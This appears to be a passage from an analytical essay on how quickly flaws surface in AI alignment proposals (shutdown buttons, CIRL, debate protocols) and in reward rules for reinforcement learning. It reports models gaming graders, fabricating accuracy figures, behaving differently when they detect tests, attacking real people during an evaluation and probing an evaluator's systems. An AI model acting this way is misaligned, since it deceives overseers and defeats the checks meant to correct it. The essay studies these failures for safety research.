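The faulty robot prefers the risky plan for both values of θ. The human's orders can only give it information about θ, so the robot has no reason to follow them. In 5% of cases, θ is 1 and the robot is faulty. These cases contribute −2.5 to the human's expected payoff, and the other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected payoff is negative whatever orders the human gives.

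Carey then added a shutdown button in several ways:

| Design | Best expected result for the human |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Below 0 |
| Programmers hard-code obedience | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can take a route where the button doesn't work | Below 0 |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| The same, with a simple form of utility indifference, if the other route costs the robot a little | Above 0 |
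| The same, if the other route earns the robot a little | Below 0 |

With the large reward, even a robot with the correct formula shuts down and does nothing useful. The last two rows show that utility indifference is fragile, because the outcome depends on whether avoiding the button has a small disadvantage or a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

The earlier theorems assume that the robot reasons correctly from correct beliefs. Carey's example falls outside those assumptions, much as Needham argued that Lowe's attack fell outside the protocol's, so it doesn't refute the theorems. But people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, for example because a formula is wrong, and the theorems don't cover that situation.

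### How new the objection was

Carey's paper appeared 15 months after the one that introduced CIRL, but Soares and colleagues had made the general objection 17 months before CIRL was published. They considered an agent that is told to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how to do so. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being stopped from drugging people. Carey added a demonstration of the problem within CIRL, with numbers and several attempted repairs.

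One possible repair was to have the robot follow orders for a trial period and keep deferring if it couldn't predict them accurately. Carey found a counterexample in which a programming error makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the human's choices perfectly during the trial, then always performs the bad action. Carey preferred a small, verified shutdown module that the robot has no reason to remove, and thought it "quite feasible" to design one within the CIRL framework.

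Later work found other limits:

- Carey and Everitt describe a robot that manipulates a person into giving distorted answers and then corrects for the distortion. If it is wrong about how the manipulation affects the person, the expected result falls from above 2/3 to −2/3. A robot that simply asks and obeys gets 2/3 in both cases.
- *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Carey's example shows that uncertainty about θ is not enough if the formula is wrong.
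- *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proved that observation sometimes can't identify a goal. Suppose one action is best for someone who wants tea, while that action and one other are equally good for someone who wants coffee. A robot that starts out evenly divided can become only two-thirds sure of tea after seeing the shared action, however rational the person is.

### AI safety via debate

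Debate is a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, supported the idea with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. By this theorem, for every such problem there is a fast judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

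For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. She has to split her claim between the two halves of the range, say 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. The upper half really contains 73, so Bob challenges that half. Alice must then split that claim in the same way, and after about ten rounds only one number is left. The judge can easily check whether it is prime.

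Bob wins only if he can tell which half is wrong. The theorem assumes optimal play, which guarantees that he can, but optimal play may take far more computation than any real AI system could perform.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes reported on experiments with human debaters that exposed this problem. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters defending a wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents couldn't rebut simply. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters may know that such an argument contains an error, but neither can find it with a realistic amount of work.

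*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example that it traces to Barnes. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor x to find out which.

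The flaw became public about two years after the proposal. As with CIRL, the original theorem was true but assumed something that real systems would lack. Experiments showed how easily ordinary people produce such arguments, which working through the theorem would not necessarily have revealed.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered the first formal repair, with one of its theorems formalized in the proof assistant Lean. Its protocol let an honest debater win with limited computation, but debaters had to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any step, which gave up much of the efficiency that had made debate attractive. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still described obfuscated arguments as the primary way a debate protocol could fail to reach the right answer.

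### Prover–estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability instead of having to find the error. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate was, and in the last round a person's judgment replaces his estimates.

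Suppose one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Since Alice can't identify the false one, she will probably choose a true one. Bob's estimate for that subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so her reward is tiny.

This means Bob could use small doubts about many subclaims to reject an honest prover's correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies support. If 40 of 60 studies are favorable, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If ten of the 40 fail at random, each has a 25% chance of failing and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 necessary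 steps is much less stable. If one random step is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

An honest prover may lose if the stability requirement isn't met, though a dishonest one can't gain from breaking it. The protocol therefore can't settle some questions even if both debaters know the answer. Bob's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10.

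The repair was also flawed. According to a July 2026 revision, the main theorem in the original preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who joined the paper as authors found and fixed the error, which had been public for 13 months.

### The 2026 criticism and a simpler protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) criticized two other features of the protocol in October. The protocol guaranteed honesty only on average across many questions, so Alice might still profit from lying on a particular one. Bob's winning strategy could also depend in complicated ways on Alice's, which makes training harder. Jonah Brown-Cohen, the lead author of the 2025 protocol, co-wrote the paper.

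In their replacement, Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob either picks one to examine or wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice claims that 40 of 60 studies support a drug when at most 30 do. At least ten of those 40 claims must be false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one at random. Over five equally stable levels, his chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1 in 1,024. A few thousand debates would almost certainly expose the lie, although the full argument contains about 780 million claims at the lowest level.

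Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. But an argument that rests on 50 favorable studies out of 99 would lose even if it were correct, because one mistake would overturn it. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can ask for human judgments but can't use any knowledge of how people make them. The need for stable arguments is therefore a limit on this kind of debate in general, not just on the 2025 design.

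### Why these flaws surfaced sooner

| Proposal | Flaw | Published | First report | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | No reason to preserve the off switch | 2010 | 2015 | 4 to 5 years |
| CIRL | A wrong reward formula removes the reason to obey | 2016 | 2017 | 15 months |
| Debate | Obfuscated arguments | 2018 | 2020 | About 2 years |
| Prover–estimator debate | Incorrect definition of stability | 2025 | 2026 | 13 months |

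The flaws in WPA2, OCB2 and the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol went unnoticed for 13 to 17 years. Those in the AI proposals were found sooner, perhaps because critics knew what to look for. The 2015 paper had listed what a corrigible agent should do, so anyone could check a new proposal against it. Similar knowledge helped critics of Germany's revised electoral law find its flaw within months. The AI flaws may also have been easier to find, since Carey's example and the coin toss each need only a few lines of arithmetic. But Lowe's attack on Needham–Schroeder was also short, and it took 17 years to find.

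There is better evidence that the researchers tested their own work. Armstrong helped to report the failures of utility indifference, Christiano worked with Barnes on obfuscated arguments, and Irving and Brown-Cohen kept revising debate. Carey was not an author of the CIRL paper, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported Carey's paper as well as the 2015 paper on corrigibility. These researchers were looking for failures and could publish the ones they found. They also had no users to alarm or standard to withdraw, whereas Medicare's officials had a program to defend. Still, with only four flaws and no record of the hours spent on each proposal, we can't separate this effect from the advantage of knowing where to look.

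The flaws found so far may also be only the easier ones. Debate is eight years old, so none of its known flaws can have stayed hidden for 17 years. Suppose each of the three original proposals has one more flaw, with a constant discovery hazard of 5% a year. Given the proposals' ages of about 16, 10 and 8 years, the chance that people would have found all three flaws by now is only about 7%. The table would show the same short latencies whether or not such flaws remain. Nayebi's theorems and the latest debate protocol are both less than a year old, so the fact that no one has published a flaw in either is very weak evidence that they have none.

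## How far the record applies to AI goal specifications

Utility indifference, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and debate are short enough that people can look for flaws in them on paper. Most AI systems in use instead get their goals through reinforcement learning, which makes a behavior more likely if it earns a high score, called a reward. The reward may come from software tests, people, or another AI model acting as a grader. A rule for computing rewards is also a goal specification, and it has a serious flaw if a system can score well while defeating the rule's purpose. The history of protocols and voting rules is a guide to flaws in reward rules only where the mechanisms are alike.

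### Recognizing a failure

Cryptographers usually agree on what counts as a break, because they can check whether an attacker forged a message or recovered a key. Needham and Lowe agreed that Charlie could pose as Alice, but differed over the protocol's assumptions.

For a narrow task, a known correct answer can likewise settle whether the specification is flawed. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined the kind of software tests developers use to reward AI models for fixing bugs. Each task came with a known correct fix. Rajan asked an AI attacker for fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and counted a task as exploitable if a passing fix behaved differently from the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger attacker, on 57.8%.

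Even with a correct fix for comparison, reviewers can disagree about whether a different fix is wrong. Rajan also ran 873 fixes from data used to train a coding model. All had passed their tests, but their code differed from the correct fix, and 169 also behaved differently from it on a case described in the bug report. An AI reviewer judged 60 of these 169 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second AI reviewer, which had not seen those verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and judged another 32 wrong.

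Broader goals have no agreed set of correct answers to check behavior against. OpenAI's Model Spec describes in ordinary English how the company's models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave the whole document to three AI judges and asked whether models' answers complied with it. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, the judges faulted all five models in 9.7% of cases when a majority had to object, but in 49.4% when one objection was enough. The scenarios forced a choice between competing values, so ordinary requests would probably cause less disagreement.

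The definition of failure can also change a measurement of ability. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

A failure can happen every week without ever being reported if nobody recognizes it. Suppose people encounter a failure r times a year and, each time, recognize and report it with probability p. The hazard rate is then roughly r × p. With 50 encounters a year, the average wait for a report is about two weeks if p is one in two, and 20 years if p is one in a thousand. If p is zero, the flaw is never reported, and the public record looks the same as that of a goal with no flaw.

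But people can recognize some failures without a complete definition of a good outcome. German judges could see that a party should not lose seats by winning votes, though they had no formula for a fair election. Similarly, anyone can check whether an AI system shut down when asked. Failures are hardest to recognize in work that people can't easily check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives AI safety research as an example of a field where cheating would be especially dangerous for this reason.

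### Training as a search for flaws

There is good reason to expect faults in a reinforcement learning reward to surface sooner than flaws in a protocol. During training, the system tries many behaviors, and the ones that score well are strengthened, including any that exploit a fault in the reward. Running a protocol involves no such search, so the flaw in Needham and Schroeder's design stayed hidden until a person thought of the right case.

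*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often trained models exploit such faults. Thirteen models from four companies worked on multi-step tasks using a command line and a set of files. A grader outside their reach recomputed the correct results, and automatic rules searched the logs for six kinds of exploit. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, but it found the grader's index and copied the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, found that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

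| Models and conditions | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on example answers | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model | 13.9% |
| All models, usual setup | 6.5% |
| All models, with stricter checks and less access to files | 0.8% |

The two DeepSeek models share a base but differ in all their later training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But at all four companies, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning had higher rates. Newer models behave this way too. UK AISI reported that every model it tested for cheating had attempted it.

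*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect flaws as well. It proves that when a system can choose from a large set of behaviors, it is essentially unavoidable that an imperfect reward will rank some worse behavior above a better one. Many of these flaws may be trivial, and the theorem does not establish how many are serious.

A system can learn an exploit during training without anyone reporting it. One fix in Rajan's sample recognized the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. It passed, so it went into the training data as a success. A high score doesn't show whether the system did the task or exploited the reward, so developers have to check.

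Training also changes the system that finds the flaw. A model that earns rewards through an exploit learns to do similar things again, whereas a cipher stays the same after someone attacks it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that this behavior carried over to a separate set of programming problems, where 5% to 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. So people may discover a faulty reward sooner than a faulty protocol, but by then it may already have shaped the model.

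### Rare and high-stakes conditions

Germany's negative vote weight became widely known only through an unusual event, the delayed vote in Dresden. An AI system's goal could also fail only in unusual circumstances. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test with a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure. A service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten failures a day.

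Whether tests reveal an exploit depends on task difficulty as well as rarity. Thaman made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%. These two increases are too small to be conclusive alone, but a rise in all 13 models is hard to attribute to chance. Finding no exploits on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that there will be none on hard ones.

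Cryptographers can sometimes find a rare failure by studying a design's structure, as they did with the weak keys in LEDAcrypt. Developers can study a reward rule in the same way, but the goal a model learns from it is not written down anywhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. A reward for a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT happened to favor metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI applied that reward only when training the Nerdy personality, but the metaphors also became more common when ChatGPT wasn't using that personality, which nobody could have predicted from the reward rule alone.

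Unlike election officials, who can't rerun a vote, AI developers can copy a model and test it millions of times in conditions they choose. But the most dangerous conditions are the hardest to imitate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the relevant risks arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to AI. A model given such work therefore has good reason to suspect that it is being tested.

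### The value of a clean test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) and other research from that year found that AI models can often tell an evaluation from real use. The Needham–Schroeder protocol cannot make this distinction, and would respond in the same way to a researcher and a thief.

A model's ability to recognize tests matters if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous goal, and a test exposes 80% of those, while the other models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If dangerous models instead recognize 90% of tests and behave well whenever they do, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%, so developers learn almost nothing from it.

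The evidence on whether models act this way is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. But Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, according to cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In the post, cheema complained that Anthropic had not estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

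A model can also pass a test because it has learned to seek high scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style, and OpenAI leadership or users who wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones. In a similar experiment on honesty, whether a late version kept its promises depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Such a model could do well on a safety test as long as it believed the grader rewarded safety.

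A failed test keeps more of its value as evidence than a passed one. During a British cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model, in replications, often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation.

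This asymmetry makes an improving record hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse behavior too. If future models show much less misbehavior, METR could become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection.

### Repair after release

ISO could remove OCB2, and WPA2's designers could publish a corrected standard, though their first fix failed. Repairing an AI system's goal requires someone to notice the failure, find its cause and change every copy in use. Developers can do this while they control the copies, but they can't recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded.

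The goblin case shows that a flaw can be repaired, but only within limits. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after GPT-5.1, and found the cause only after a larger increase in GPT-5.4. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. Although anyone could count the failures by searching for a word, the flaw still reached GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The company had to add an instruction to suppress the habit in its coding product.

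Some argue that gradual deployment keeps errors correctable. A developer can release a system to a few users with limited permissions, watch what goes wrong, and fix it before extending access. This argument is strongest when serious failures resemble smaller ones that appear earlier. UK AISI describes a model that, when faced with an impossible task, tried to reach the institute's evaluation system by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, and the institute then strengthened its security.

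The opposing view is that some errors could not be corrected. A failure that depends on wide access or great ability will not appear during a cautious trial, and it may do permanent harm the first time it occurs. The system may also resist repair, the problem utility indifference was meant to solve. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a model to stop misbehaving may only teach it what the grader rewards, without changing its goals.

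These views conflict only over failures that give no early warning. Gradual deployment should reveal frequent, visible and reversible failures sooner, and these probably include most of the failures users meet. But it offers little protection against a failure that first appears when people can no longer stop the system. The history of protocols can't show how common such failures are, because no protocol in it could resist its own replacement.

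### What each practice would need

To state assumptions, people must know what they are assuming and have a way to check each assumption on the trained system. Theoretical proposals, such as Nayebi's conditions for corrigibility, already make their assumptions explicit. For trained models, developers have at least tested whether clear instructions matter. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that coding agents exploited tests far more often when the task was ambiguous. The tests for those tasks rejected some reasonable solutions, so the agents may have cheated partly because an honest solution could fail.

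Offering rewards for breaking a fixed target requires a frozen specification, a rule for deciding what counts as a break, and someone willing to pay for one. Rajan's audit had a frozen set of tests and a correct fix for each, and the first round of attacks on 50 tasks cost $1.43. The audit offered no prize to outsiders, and its target was tests rather than a general goal. In a contest to break the Model Spec, judges who agree 70% of the time would often disagree about who had won.

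To check the combined system, developers need the trained model, realistic conditions and a reliable way to spot misbehavior. Williams and colleagues tried this at OpenAI by removing the later replies from real ChatGPT conversations and having a new model write the next answer. They used these answers to predict how often each kind of misbehavior would occur after release. In a retrospective test, the method would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. But for GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. The method also depends on private conversations that outside reviewers can't see, although a public collection gave useful but less accurate forecasts.

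Machine-checked proof needs a formal statement of the goal that matches what people want. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem as a foundation for specifying rewards. The theorem shows that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, some numerical score represents them, but it doesn't show that a particular reward is the right score. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) fixes the formal statement in advance, and *Turing Agent* (2026) has a separate AI agent write it, but neither approach settles whether the statement matches what people want.

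AI reviewers need a way to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. When Rajan hid the correct fix from the attacker, 31% of the "exploits" that passed the tests were the correct fix. AI-written repairs were also unreliable, since 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct fix. Rajan caught these mistakes by running the code, a check that isn't possible for a principle such as honesty.

Disagreement between models offers a partial substitute. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios and found over 70,000 in which twelve models gave substantially different responses. In the scenarios where OpenAI's five models differed most, all five failed the compliance check about 13 times as often as in those where they differed least, and some of these cases exposed contradictions in the Model Spec itself. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven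 Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar method to find ambiguous wording in rules for classifying conversations. It recommends using judges from different companies, because related models share biases and may all misread a rule the same way. Even so, the method can't find a mistake that all the models share.
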